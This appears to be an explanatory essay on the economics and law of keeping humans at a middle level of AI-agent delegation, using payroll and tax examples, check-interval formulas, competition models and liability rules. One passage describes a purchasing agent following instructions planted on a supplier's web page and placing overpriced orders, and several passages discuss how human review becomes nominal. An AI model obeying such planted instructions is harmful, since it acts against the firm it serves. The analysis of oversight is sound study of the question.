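# Forces that could keep humans involved at a middle level of AI delegation

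## What a middle level of delegation is and what pushes against it

AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out work in many steps, such as reading files and running software, and use the results to choose what to do next. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide on the delegation granularity, which is the amount of work the AI does between one human decision and the next. The granularity is fine when a person approves every action and coarse when a person hands over a whole project. At a middle level, a human sets or approves the plan or the subgoals (parts of the job with results that someone can check) and leaves the individual actions to the agent.

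OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement in the company's own laboratory. Researchers there direct agents and hand them clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Observers disagree about whether such an arrangement can last. Removing people saves money and time, but courts, insurers, professional bodies, regulators, embarrassing mistakes and wary customers may give a firm reasons to keep them involved.

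### One job at four levels

Suppose a company with 400 hourly workers wants its payroll program to calculate overtime. US federal law sets overtime pay at one and a half times a worker's "regular rate", which generally includes production bonuses as well as the hourly wage. An agent that overlooks the bonus will write a program that runs without errors but slightly underpays people. A worker on $20 an hour who works 50 hours and earns a $100 bonus should receive $1,210 for the week. If the program leaves the bonus out of the rate, the worker receives $1,200.

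At the finest level, a programmer approves each command. She sees every request to open a file, change some lines or run a test, and she can stop a dangerous one, such as a command that would delete the table of past payslips. The bonus mistake also appears in one of these requests, as one edited line among hundreds, but someone who answers a request every minute is probably not thinking about wage law. The check interval, the amount of AI work between two human checks, is tiny, and the agent spends much of the day waiting for approval.

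At the next level up, the human approves a plan. The agent proposes to find the hours above 40, multiply them by one and a half times the hourly wage, add the sum to the payslip and test the result on last month's records. A payroll manager who cannot read code can see what is wrong with the second step and correct it before the agent writes any code. She would not catch the command that wipes the table, and she cannot tell whether the code will follow the plan unless some subgoals come with their own checks, such as sample payslips she has worked out by hand.

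When the human approves only the finished feature, she sees a program that runs and a page of passed tests. If the agent misread the law and based both the code and the tests on that misreading, the tests will pass even though the program is wrong. She can still recalculate a few payslips and reject the feature, but correcting it at this stage means redoing finished work, so she will be strongly tempted to accept it.

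At the coarsest level, a director asks the agent to pay everyone correctly for the year and cut the cost of running payroll by a tenth. The agent decides that overtime needs a new program, then writes and installs it. The director sees the annual totals and any complaints. If every week were like the one above for all 400 workers, the shortfall would be $208,000 by the end of the year. She can order back pay and change next year's instructions, but the wrong payslips have already gone out.

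The middle of this range shifts with the size of the job. Approving the overtime feature ends one job, but it is only a checkpoint in a product release with forty features. People may therefore keep a middle position while each of their decisions covers more and more work. The level of delegation in practice can also differ from the level on paper. A manager who approves every plan without reading it has handed over about as much as the director has. This is nominal oversight, in which a human is formally in charge but rarely changes or stops anything. Usage records give some idea of how common it is.

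### What the human step costs

Suppose the overtime feature costs $30 in AI work and $60 in human review, with the $60 covering both the reviewer's time and the delay while the agent waits. Review is then 67% of the $90 total. If the price of the AI work falls 13-fold, to $2.31, the same review becomes 96% of a $62.31 total.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, hard science and games of skill. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. The decline is fastest when models first reach a score, at a rate of 75-fold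 a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

All these figures assume a fixed level of performance, but firms often don't keep it fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of a given performance level fell steeply, yet the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. A firm that spends its savings on a stronger model each year may see no change in the human share.

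| What happens to the $30 of AI work after a year | AI cost | Review cost | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30.00 | $60 | 67% |
| Same performance, average price fall (13-fold) | $2.31 | $60 | 96% |
| Same performance, at the slower pace of an older level (4.7-fold) | $6.38 | $60 | 90% |
| Firm buys a stronger model at the old cost | $30.00 | $60 | 67% |

Two commenters on the Epoch AI post raised further doubts. Nils Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so part of the price fall may be subsidy. Another, signing as Mira, expected the cost of a completed and checked piece of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, since it includes retries, checking software and the person who signs off. Mira's point seems right, and it is close to the same observation as the 96%, that the human part of the job is the part that isn't getting cheaper.

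The percentages can also mislead because removing the review saves $60 both before and after the price fall. The review pays for itself whenever it prevents more than $60 of loss on average, whatever the AI costs. But the price fall weakens the firm against a rival that has dropped the review. That rival could once do the job for a third of the firm's cost and can now do it for one twenty-seventh. With AI work at $2.31 a job, a company can also afford to order a hundred features where it used to order five, and all hundred wait for the same reviewer. Cost pressure therefore comes from both the gain a firm gets by removing a human step and the loss it suffers if only its rivals do so, and cheaper AI mostly increases that loss.

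As AI improves, reviewing its work becomes less valuable because the review finds fewer mistakes. The usual measure of this improvement is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by giving models and skilled people the same tasks and fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

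If the payroll overtime feature would take a programmer three working days, an agent in early 2025 could be trusted with only small pieces of it, so people had to work at the level of subgoals. The whole feature now falls within the horizon, so a technical limit that used to keep people at the middle level has largely gone, at least for well-specified software. Anything that still keeps them there must come from outside the technology or from models still failing half the time on tasks at their horizon.

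It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can act alone. The human completion times behind it come from people new to the project, comparable to a new hire or contractor, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

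Figures from inside companies are lower. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with extrapolations of METR's trend at a stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tested six models on the group's real work, and none met its standard for an employee. Reviewers therefore still have a good deal to catch, but the amount is shrinking at a rate nobody has measured well outside software.

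### Six forces that could hold a human in place

Against this pressure stand six forces, and each would keep the payroll manager at her desk by a different route.

If the company is liable for back pay and penalties because of what its program did, a reviewer who reduces that liability may be worth her wages. If the company insures against this risk, the insurer can make human review a condition of cover or refuse to cover a class of loss, in a clause called an exclusion. Professional licensing reserves certain acts for license holders. Software may draft a prescription or a structural drawing, but in many places only a doctor or a registered engineer can sign it.

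Regulation can require a human decision at every firm in a field, regardless of the AI's record. When customers or newspapers notice an error, the damage to the firm can frighten managers into restoring a human step. Errors that nobody notices create no such pressure, and a $10 shortfall on a payslip may go unnoticed for years. User trust keeps humans involved when customers refuse a service with no human present or will pay extra for a person. Psychologists have described one source of this refusal as algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people.

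These forces respond differently to progress in AI. Pressure from liability, insurance and the consequences of visible errors depends on how much damage the AI is likely to do, so it should weaken as AI makes fewer mistakes, unless the amounts at stake grow faster than the error rate falls. A licensing rule or statute stays in force until someone repeals it, but it usually requires a person to sign or be present and has much less influence on how carefully that person checks the work. Trust could rise or fall, since people sometimes distrust reliable systems and rely on poor ones.

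### Three meanings of "stable"

Someone who predicts that the middle level will be stable may mean any of three things. The first is that the human step will still exist in ten years. The second is that it will survive better technology. These differ because a human step can last ten years only because the AI stayed poor, which gives little reason to expect it to last longer. The third is that the human will still improve the results, by correcting plans and stopping some features from shipping.

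Human involvement can last for years, survive improvements in AI, or affect outcomes without doing all three. A law that requires a signature on every payroll run could stay in force through several generations of AI even if the signatory never changes a figure. A company might keep a reviewer only because its agent makes a mistake in every fifth feature. That reviewer changes outcomes every week but will no longer be needed once the mistakes stop. A count of years is enough to show that human involvement has lasted. Showing that it survives improvements in AI requires a case in which the technology clearly improved and the human stayed. Showing that it affects outcomes requires records of what reviewers changed and, ideally, whether they were right.

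### Two expectations

The best-known case for a slow handover is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes, and adoption requires organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and the need for real-world testing to slow the handover further.

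They think audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access and automatic cut-offs offer ways to control AI between the extremes of perfect alignment and a human inspecting every output. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and keeping it under control. They also think the market encourages good control, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to add to that incentive.

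Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued the opposite in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to the proposal that AI should be a "tool" that only advises and leaves humans to act. His economic argument is that requiring a human to approve each step makes the system slower and more expensive, so those who let the AI act will outcompete those who don't. He also argued that an AI that can choose its own experiments, data and computations will become more capable than one that waits for people to choose them. If he is right, review leaves a firm with a weaker system as well as added wages and delay, and the $60 figure doesn't account for the weaker system.

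In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues extended the economic argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need shrinks and people lose much of their influence, even if no AI ever seizes power. Each replacement may look sensible by itself. The paper lists mandatory human oversight of important decisions among possible remedies, but Kulveit and his colleagues worry that anyone who adopts such remedies will be at a disadvantage to competitors who do not.

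Later writing by both camps has narrowed the gap somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a follow-up guide that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025, they published an article with *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario describes very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They also wrote that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems, but this is a recommendation, and firms may not follow it. Kapoor still has doubts about AI's capabilities. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful; Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot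 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Kulveit replied to critics in a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that people who discuss one institution tend to assume some other institution will stay under human control and put things right. This objection applies directly to the hope that law will keep humans in the loop, which assumes a legislature that still answers to people. The objection may be serious over a century, but it is weaker over the next ten years, when the legislators and most of the voters they answer to will still be human.

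The disagreement about that shorter period is largely over whether a force binds all competitors at once. A statute, or an exclusion that every insurer adopts, removes the rival who does the job for $2.31, at least within one country, while one firm's caution leaves that rival in business. Payroll falls between these cases because wage law sets what the worker must receive but lets the employer decide whether any human reads the program that calculates it.

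## Economic models of how much work to hand over between checks

A company that keeps its payroll manager involved still has to decide how often she checks the agent's work. If she checks every few minutes, the company pays mostly for her time, and if she checks once a month, it pays mostly for mistakes that went unnoticed. Economists call the cheapest choice an interior optimum when it lies between such extremes, and a corner solution when it is to check everything or nothing. Whether the middle level of delegation can last depends on which of the two a firm faces, and on whether an interior optimum shifts as AI improves.

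### The best interval between two checks

Let the agent work for s hours between checks, and let each check cost r dollars, including the time the agent spends waiting. Checking then costs r/s for each hour of AI work. Suppose the agent makes mistakes at random, λ of them per hour, and each mistake costs w dollars for every hour it goes unnoticed. In a stretch of s hours the agent makes λs mistakes on average. Some come early and some late, so a typical mistake has been running for s/2 hours when the check catches it. The stretch loses λs × s/2 × w, which is λws/2 per hour. Altogether:

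cost per hour = r/s + λws/2

The first term falls as s grows and the second rises in a straight line. The sum is smallest where the two slopes cancel, at r/s² = λw/2, so the best interval is

s* = √(2r/λw)

At that point the two terms are equal, and the firm spends as much on checking as it loses to mistakes.

If a check costs $60, an agent makes one mistake every 20 hours on average (λ = 0.05), and each hour a mistake goes unnoticed costs $240, then the best interval between checks is s* = √(2 × 60 / (0.05 × 240)) = √(120/12), or about 3.2 hours.

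| Hours between checks | Checking, per hour | Mistakes, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $120.00 | $3.00 | $123.00 |
| 1 | $60.00 | $6.00 | $66.00 |
| 3.2 | $19.00 | $19.00 | $38.00 |
| 8 | $7.50 | $48.00 | $55.50 |
| 40 | $1.50 | $240.00 | $241.50 |

The cost curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more. Few firms know their agent's error rate, but a firm can misjudge it by a factor of four and still keep costs within 25% of the minimum.

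Computer operators faced the same problem long before AI agents. A long job could crash at random, and saving its progress took time, but restarting from the beginning took more. In 1974, Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the best gap between saves is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). For an IBM installation he knew, with 15 seconds per save and nearly 15 hours between failures, the best gap was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the result for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

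The formula for how much work to hand over between human checks is Young's, with money in place of machine time. But Young assumed that operators notice a failure at about the time it happens. An agent that leaves the bonus out of the overtime rate does not crash, so the mistake can go unnoticed, and a check helps only if the checker sees it.

### What happens as the agent improves

If mistakes become 16 times rarer, falling to one every 320 hours, the best interval between checks grows fourfold, to about 12.6 hours, and the total cost falls from $38 an hour to $9.50. If error rates halved each time METR's time horizon doubled, that drop in mistakes would take a little over 14 months.

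Suppose the overtime feature takes the agent 24 hours. At the old error rate the manager would check the work seven or eight times, and at the new one about twice. If the error rate halved twice more, the best interval between checks would be 25 hours, so she would see only the finished feature, and the middle level would disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it.

If the cost of a check, r, doesn't change, the interval would stay at 3.2 hours only if w rose 16-fold, to $3,840 an hour. A 16-fold fall in r would also keep it there, but that leaves $3.75 for each check, which pays for less than four minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour.

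The share of checks with a mistake to find also falls, from about one in six at the old error rate to about one in 25 at the new rate and longer interval. If a reviewer rarely changes anything, her review may be a formality, or she may be checking a good agent at the optimal times. Counting her interventions is not enough to tell which.

### How each force enters the formula

Liability affects w because the company counts only the part of a loss that it expects to pay. The payroll mistake costs 400 workers $4,000 a week, or $100 for each hour of a 40-hour week, but it costs the company nothing until somebody claims the money. If the law makes the company pay four times as much, the best interval between checks halves. Publicity has the same effect when an error would drive customers away. Insurance that covers the whole loss pushes the company's w towards zero, and an exclusion restores it.

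This reasoning applies only to losses that grow until someone checks. If the agent deletes the table of past payslips, all the damage happens at once, and a check three hours later can't reduce it. A heavier penalty for that kind of accident gives the company a reason to block the command in advance, which software can often do without a person.

Losses can also grow too fast for people to catch. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, discuss the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The best interval between checks would be about seven seconds at that rate of loss, with the same $60 check and error rate as before. A firm losing money that fast needs automatic limits, so higher stakes favour a human reviewer only up to a point.

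A legal mandate caps s. Suppose a rule requires a check every four hours and the agent has improved 16-fold. The company now pays $16.50 an hour where it would have chosen to pay $9.50. Economists call the $7 difference the shadow price of the rule, and Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, expect firms to lobby against such a cost. A firm could also avoid most of the cost quietly by having someone sign every four hours but read carefully only at every third signature, which brings the cost back to about $9.50. The rule would then keep a human present, but two of every three checks would involve no careful reading.

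Professional licensing can require a signature, but it also raises r, the cost of a check, because only a license holder may do the checking. If that cost rises from $60 to $240, the best interval between checks doubles, so any extra checking would happen only because the rule requires it.

User trust can lower r. If a customer pays $20 extra for human attention, the net cost of a $60 check falls to $40. If the customer pays $60 extra, the check is free to the firm, however good the AI has become. Better tools for reviewers also lower r. If software that highlights risky lines cuts the cost of a check from $60 to $15, the best interval between checks halves to 1.6 hours. Cheaper review therefore leads people to check more often, and it may be the most welcome of these forces because the firm wants it anyway.

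### Checks that miss things

The calculation so far assumes that a check catches every mistake. Suppose it catches each one with probability q, and that a mistake it misses runs on until a later check finds it. On average it takes 1/q checks to find a mistake, so the mistake runs for s(1/q − 1/2) hours and the cost per hour becomes r/s + λws(1/q − 1/2). With the original numbers:

| Chance that a check catches a mistake | Best interval | Total cost per hour |
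|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 hours | $38 |
| 80% | 2.6 hours | $46 |
| 50% | 1.8 hours | $66 |
| 20% | 1.1 hours | $114 |

A weaker reviewer costs more and has to check more often, but only if each check is a new chance to catch the same mistake. A manager who does not know that bonuses count towards overtime will miss that error at every check. If she cannot recognise half of all mistakes, extra checks catch only the other half, and the best interval between checks lengthens to 4.5 hours. The mistakes she cannot recognise continue until a worker or an auditor finds them.

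Misses that persist from one check to the next are probably common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people overseeing a coding agent ran generic checks, so they felt confident while missing silent defects. Repeating the same check an hour later would presumably miss the same defects.

Checking very often may also make each check worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse work when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. If q falls as s shrinks, very short intervals cost even more than the first table shows, and the best interval is longer.

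A system's average error rate is a poor guide to how much human work it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Which moments to check

Evenly spaced checks make sense if every hour of work is alike, but in most jobs an early mistake does more harm because later steps build on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built this into a model of multi-step tasks in *When Should Users Check?*, after watching eight people supervise agents. In most trials, people looked at the result, searched back for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything after that point. The model adds up the expected time for each of these stages and works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints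 that minimize the total.

Zhou and colleagues then tried the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks along the way cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Almost all of the gain came from tasks in which the agent went wrong early, where the extra checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the agent went wrong in the middle and added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

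The study's design makes checking look somewhat more useful than it is. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, whereas agents with the model's assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step would go wrong in about two-thirds of runs. Only a few minutes of time were at stake in the study.

Still, the finding about early mistakes is the best support in these models for the middle level in particular, rather than for human checking in general. A wrong plan is the earliest mistake an agent can make, and the payroll manager need only read four lines to correct one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents show people a plan before starting.

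*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) addresses a similar scheduling problem and includes a factor for how much error survives each check. It treats the number of checks as set by what the person is willing or able to do, so it can help a reviewer use her time well but doesn't show whether a firm will keep paying for that time.

### Models in which the middle can vanish

In the check-interval formula, the best interval grows as the error rate falls but never becomes infinite, because a mistake keeps costing money until a check finds it. Real mistakes usually come to light on their own eventually, when a worker complains or a bank transfer fails. If that happens after 40 hours, checking is no longer worth the money once the best interval passes 40 hours, which in the running example requires the error rate to fall 160-fold.

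Darapaneni and colleagues have a model in which the end comes sooner. They let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c_r the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A further number, β, describes how far errors feed on earlier unreviewed errors. The cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Their example of errors that spread is a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing planted instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

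If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cost is a straight line in a. The firm should review everything when h is above c_r and nothing when it is below. If errors do spread, the line bends, and the cost is lowest at a* = (c_r − h)/2βh. This lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when

c_r/(1 + 2β) < h < c_r

With β = 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use, the firm should review only some actions when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is between a quarter of the review cost and the full review cost. If a review costs $60, the firm should review every action when expected harm is $60 or more, about 92% at $48, two-thirds at $30, one-third at $20, and none at $15 or below. The book's remark that full autonomy does not pay when harm is below the review cost leaves out this lower limit. Its figure of 78% autonomy for harm at "a third" of the review cost fits a ratio of 0.3, while an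 exact third gives 67%.

A fourfold fall in harm per action is therefore enough to move a firm from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing. A middle level of delegation would persist at $3 of harm per action only if β exceeded 9.5, meaning that errors spread much more strongly than in the book's example.

Srivastava and Sah model the same choice more generally. They add the cost of automation, the cost of oversight and the expected loss, which is the chance of a failure times the chance that it turns into harm times the size of the harm. They show that if all the curves bend upwards, the total is lowest at the level of automation where the slopes cancel, and that this level is lower when failures are more likely or more severe. This is correct, but it does not prove that the best level is in the middle, because a curve that bends upwards can have its lowest point at the edge of the range.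 Since the chance of failure and the size of the harm are multiplied together, a 16-fold improvement in one leaves the best level unchanged only if the other gets 16 times worse, as in the check-interval formula.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides what share of tasks to give to AI and how hard to check the results. For any given checking effort, her payoff changes linearly with the share she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. A tiny change in her skill, or in the AI's, can flip her from one to the other. Partial delegation becomes her best choice only when the model includes a penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated, which represents the difficulty of fitting AI into part of a job. Even then the range is narrow. In the paper's illustration, she delegates partially only when her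 gain from delegating is between 0 and 0.2, on a scale where the gap between success and failure is 14.

In this model, humans can stay involved even after a jump to full delegation, because a worker can delegate every task and still check the output carefully. The danger is with workers who are fast at the work but poor at spotting the AI's mistakes. When the AI gets slightly better, some of them stop doing the work and never start checking, because that is best for them but not for their employer. In the model, this is less common when employers pay workers directly for observable checking.

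AI reviewers also seem to check either everything or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model could look up as many as nine lines of a company's accounts to check another AI's draft. It looked up either none or all nine in 96% of reviews, and switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. This was a mistake, because checking only some of the lines would have been useful in that set-up. The study also compared a cheaper model plus review with a stronger model working alone. Neither let an error through on 20 sets of documents, but the reviewed version cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long. A firm that wants fewer errors can therefore sometimes spend less by using a better agent than by adding a reviewer.

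### Whether anyone is still looking

All of these models treat the reviewer's knowledge as given. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, instead model a person who has to put in effort to find out which option is best. She puts in more effort when she has the last word, because her findings then determine the decision. If the AI has the last word, she may "fall asleep at the wheel". A firm can therefore do better by leaving the decision with a person, even one whose preferences differ a little from its own.

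Putting simple numbers into their equations shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the best option is worth $100 to the firm, the manager's favourite is worth $90, and the AI identifies the best option half the time. Suppose also that the manager works out her favourite in 75% of cases if she decides and in 50% if the AI decides. The firm then expects $80 if she decides and $72.50 if the AI does. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, the manager makes less effort under both arrangements, working out her favourite in 55% of cases if she decides and in 10% if the AI does. The firm then expects $90 if she decides and $90.90 if the AI does. In general, the AI should decide once its success rate reaches the fraction of the best option's value that the manager's favourite would deliver.

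This argument supports giving people real authority, because a manager who signs whatever the agent proposes has no more reason to learn wage law than one who has no say in the decision. The argument weakens as AI improves, although Athey and colleagues show that a firm may rationally hold back an imperfect AI to keep its employees attentive.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the worry about human knowledge to the whole economy. They argue that as the cost of getting AI to do things collapses, the scarce inputs become the human capacity to tell whether the work is right (verification) and someone's willingness to stand behind it and pay if it is wrong (accountability). In their model, verifying a task costs more when the expert's wage is higher or the truth takes longer to come out, and less when the expert has more experience. The truth comes out in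 milliseconds for a compiler error but takes years for a venture investment. Firms verify when the cost is below what they are willing to pay, and liability makes them willing to pay more. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to hire expert checkers in fields like health care and finance, where failure is expensive, and to skip them where harm is spread thinly.

Catalini and colleagues also call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, unstable. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking that work. Meanwhile, each correction by a senior expert becomes training data for her replacement. In their model, if the routine work that builds experience halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too and the cost of verification doubles. In the check-interval formula, doubling r lengthens the best interval by 41%, on top of any effect from better AI. The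 arrangement that survives is one they call a "sandwich", in which humans set the intent and underwrite the result, and machines do everything in between without anyone approving the subgoals.

The paper contains no estimates, and its pessimistic path depends on how people acquire judgment. In the model, simulated practice can replace the lost junior work if someone pays for it. Pilots, for example, already learn a good deal in simulators.

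### Two firms and one check

Suppose two firms sell payroll programming, and customers want a total of 200 features a year from them. As before, the AI work on a feature costs $30 and the review costs $60. An unchecked feature does $100 of harm on average, mostly by underpaying workers. The firm pays $40 of that in compensation, and workers who never notice bear the other $60. A checked feature therefore costs a firm $90 and an unchecked one $70.

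When both firms check, each charges $100 and sells 100 features. When neither checks, competition brings the price down to $80. When only one checks, its rival charges $85 and takes the whole market, because the firm that checks would lose money at that price.

| | Firm B checks | Firm B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | A earns $1,000, B earns $1,000 | A earns $0, B earns $3,000 |
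| Firm A drops the check | A earns $3,000, B earns $0 | A earns $1,000, B earns $1,000 |

A and B each earn more by dropping the check, whatever the other does. So both drop it, and each ends up with the $1,000 it had before. Customers save $4,000 a year and workers lose $12,000.

A single cautious firm doesn't change this outcome, because it gives up its $1,000 and the features still go out unchecked. A rule that binds both firms restores the $100 price and costs neither of them anything, so a firm may reasonably lobby for a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone. The rule has to cover every seller that customers can turn to, including those abroad, and it has to cover the quality of the check. If a $5 signature satisfies the inspector, a firm that signs without reading has costs of $75 and can undercut the firm that reads. The firms would then compete by checking less carefully.

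Liability can have the same effect as a mandate here. If firms had to pay more than $60 of the $100 of harm, dropping the check would no longer be cheaper for either firm. But if the AI improves until an unchecked feature does only $50 of harm, even full liability will not make firms keep a $60 check, and arguably it should not. A mandate would still require the check, at a loss of $10 per feature.

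Catalini and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, each firm's checking also helps other firms, through shared tools and precedents, but the firm pays the whole cost itself. Firms therefore check too little whenever they bear less than the full harm, and checking disappears as their share of the harm approaches zero.

### What would hold the middle still

| What one assumes | What happens to the middle |
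|---|---|
| Losses per unnoticed hour rise as fast as errors become rarer, or checks become cheaper as fast | The interval stays fixed |
| A rule caps the interval for every competitor | The interval stays fixed, but the care taken at each check may not |
| Errors become rarer while stakes and review costs stay the same | The interval drifts, doubling with each fourfold improvement |
| The harm from unchecked work has a ceiling | The interval drifts, then checking ends |
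| The payoff is a straight line in the share delegated | There is no middle, only a jump between extremes |
| Firms bear little of the harm and rivals are free to stop checking | Checking ends, even if the AI is still poor |

The drifting interval looks like the natural default, since it needs no assumption beyond better AI. Without a law, the interval would most plausibly stay fixed because firms raise the stakes themselves. A company that comes to trust an agent with payroll for 400 workers may give it payroll for 6,400. The same bug then loses 16 times as much money per hour, which exactly offsets a 16-fold fall in errors, so the manager still checks every 3.2 hours. Nobody has measured whether firms expand what they entrust to agents at anything like that pace, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the harm from an unreviewed action either.

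## Liability law and insurance contracts

Liability law determines who must pay when an AI agent makes a mistake, and insurance can shift that cost to an insurer. Together they largely determine w, the hourly cost to the company of an unnoticed mistake.

### A wrong tax return

Suppose a tax firm uses an AI agent to prepare returns, and one client has sold shares she inherited from her father. He paid $10,000 for them, they were worth $40,000 when he died, and she sold them for $41,000. US tax law measures her gain from the value at his death, so it is $1,000. The agent measures it from the price he paid and reports $31,000. At a tax rate of 15%, she overpays by $4,500. By the time she notices, the deadline for claiming a refund, usually three years, has passed.

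If an employee approved every step, the wrong figure was on her screen among hundreds of others. If she approved only the plan, she read a line where the agent proposed subtracting the father's purchase price from the sale price. If nobody approved anything, the agent filed the return by itself.

Under negligence, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in a Harvard law journal's online digest, explains that courts often judge this by the Learned Hand formula, under which a firm is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size (B < P × L). Employers are also liable for their employees' mistakes. Because the rule on inherited shares is basic, the firm would probably owe the $4,500 if its employee approved the wrong figure or the wrong plan.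 If she approved a correct plan and the agent departed from it, the firm could argue that it had checked reasonably, and the client might bear the loss. If nobody approved anything, the firm owes the money as long as a check would have cost less than the expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm pays no matter how careful it was, so it owes $4,500 in all three cases. Courts mostly reserve this rule for dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for some defective products. Tax advice is neither, but some tax-software companies accept a limited form of strict liability by contractually promising to pay penalties caused by their programs' calculation errors.

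Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. The client would have to sue the agent's developer, and in most US states she would probably lose the case regardless of what the employee had approved. This branch of law generally covers injuries and damaged property, but not lost money alone. If an AI system had instead miscalculated a dose of medicine, the patient could have a claim. The developer would then blame whoever approved the dose, since many states reduce a defendant's share when someone else was also at fault. A developer can therefore gain from putting an approval button in its product, even if the person who presses it cannot judge what she is approving.

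### What each rule makes cheapest

Suppose 2% of returns would contain a $4,500 mistake if nobody checked them, so the expected harm is $90 a return. Reading the plan costs $15 and prevents two-thirds of that harm. Approving every step costs $80 and prevents slightly more, while signing without reading costs $2 and prevents nothing. The last four columns give the firm's expected cost per return, including any harm it has to pay for.

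| What the firm does | Harm left | Negligence, if courts judge the quality of review | Negligence, if any signature counts as care | Strict liability | Only the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves nothing | $90 | $90 | $90 | $90 | $0 |
| Signs without reading | $90 | $92 | $2 | $92 | $2 |
| Reads the plan | $30 | $15 | $15 | $45 | $15 |
| Approves every step | $20 | $80 | $80 | $100 | $80 |

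Reading the plan costs $15 and prevents $60 of harm, so a firm that skips it is negligent. Approving every step would cost another $65 and prevent only $10 more, so reasonable care does not require it. Negligence law therefore rewards the middle level if courts examine what the reviewer did, but it rewards a token signature if they check only that someone signed. Strict liability on the firm also rewards the middle level. If the developer alone pays for harm, the firm does best by automating everything, unless the developer requires review as a condition of use.

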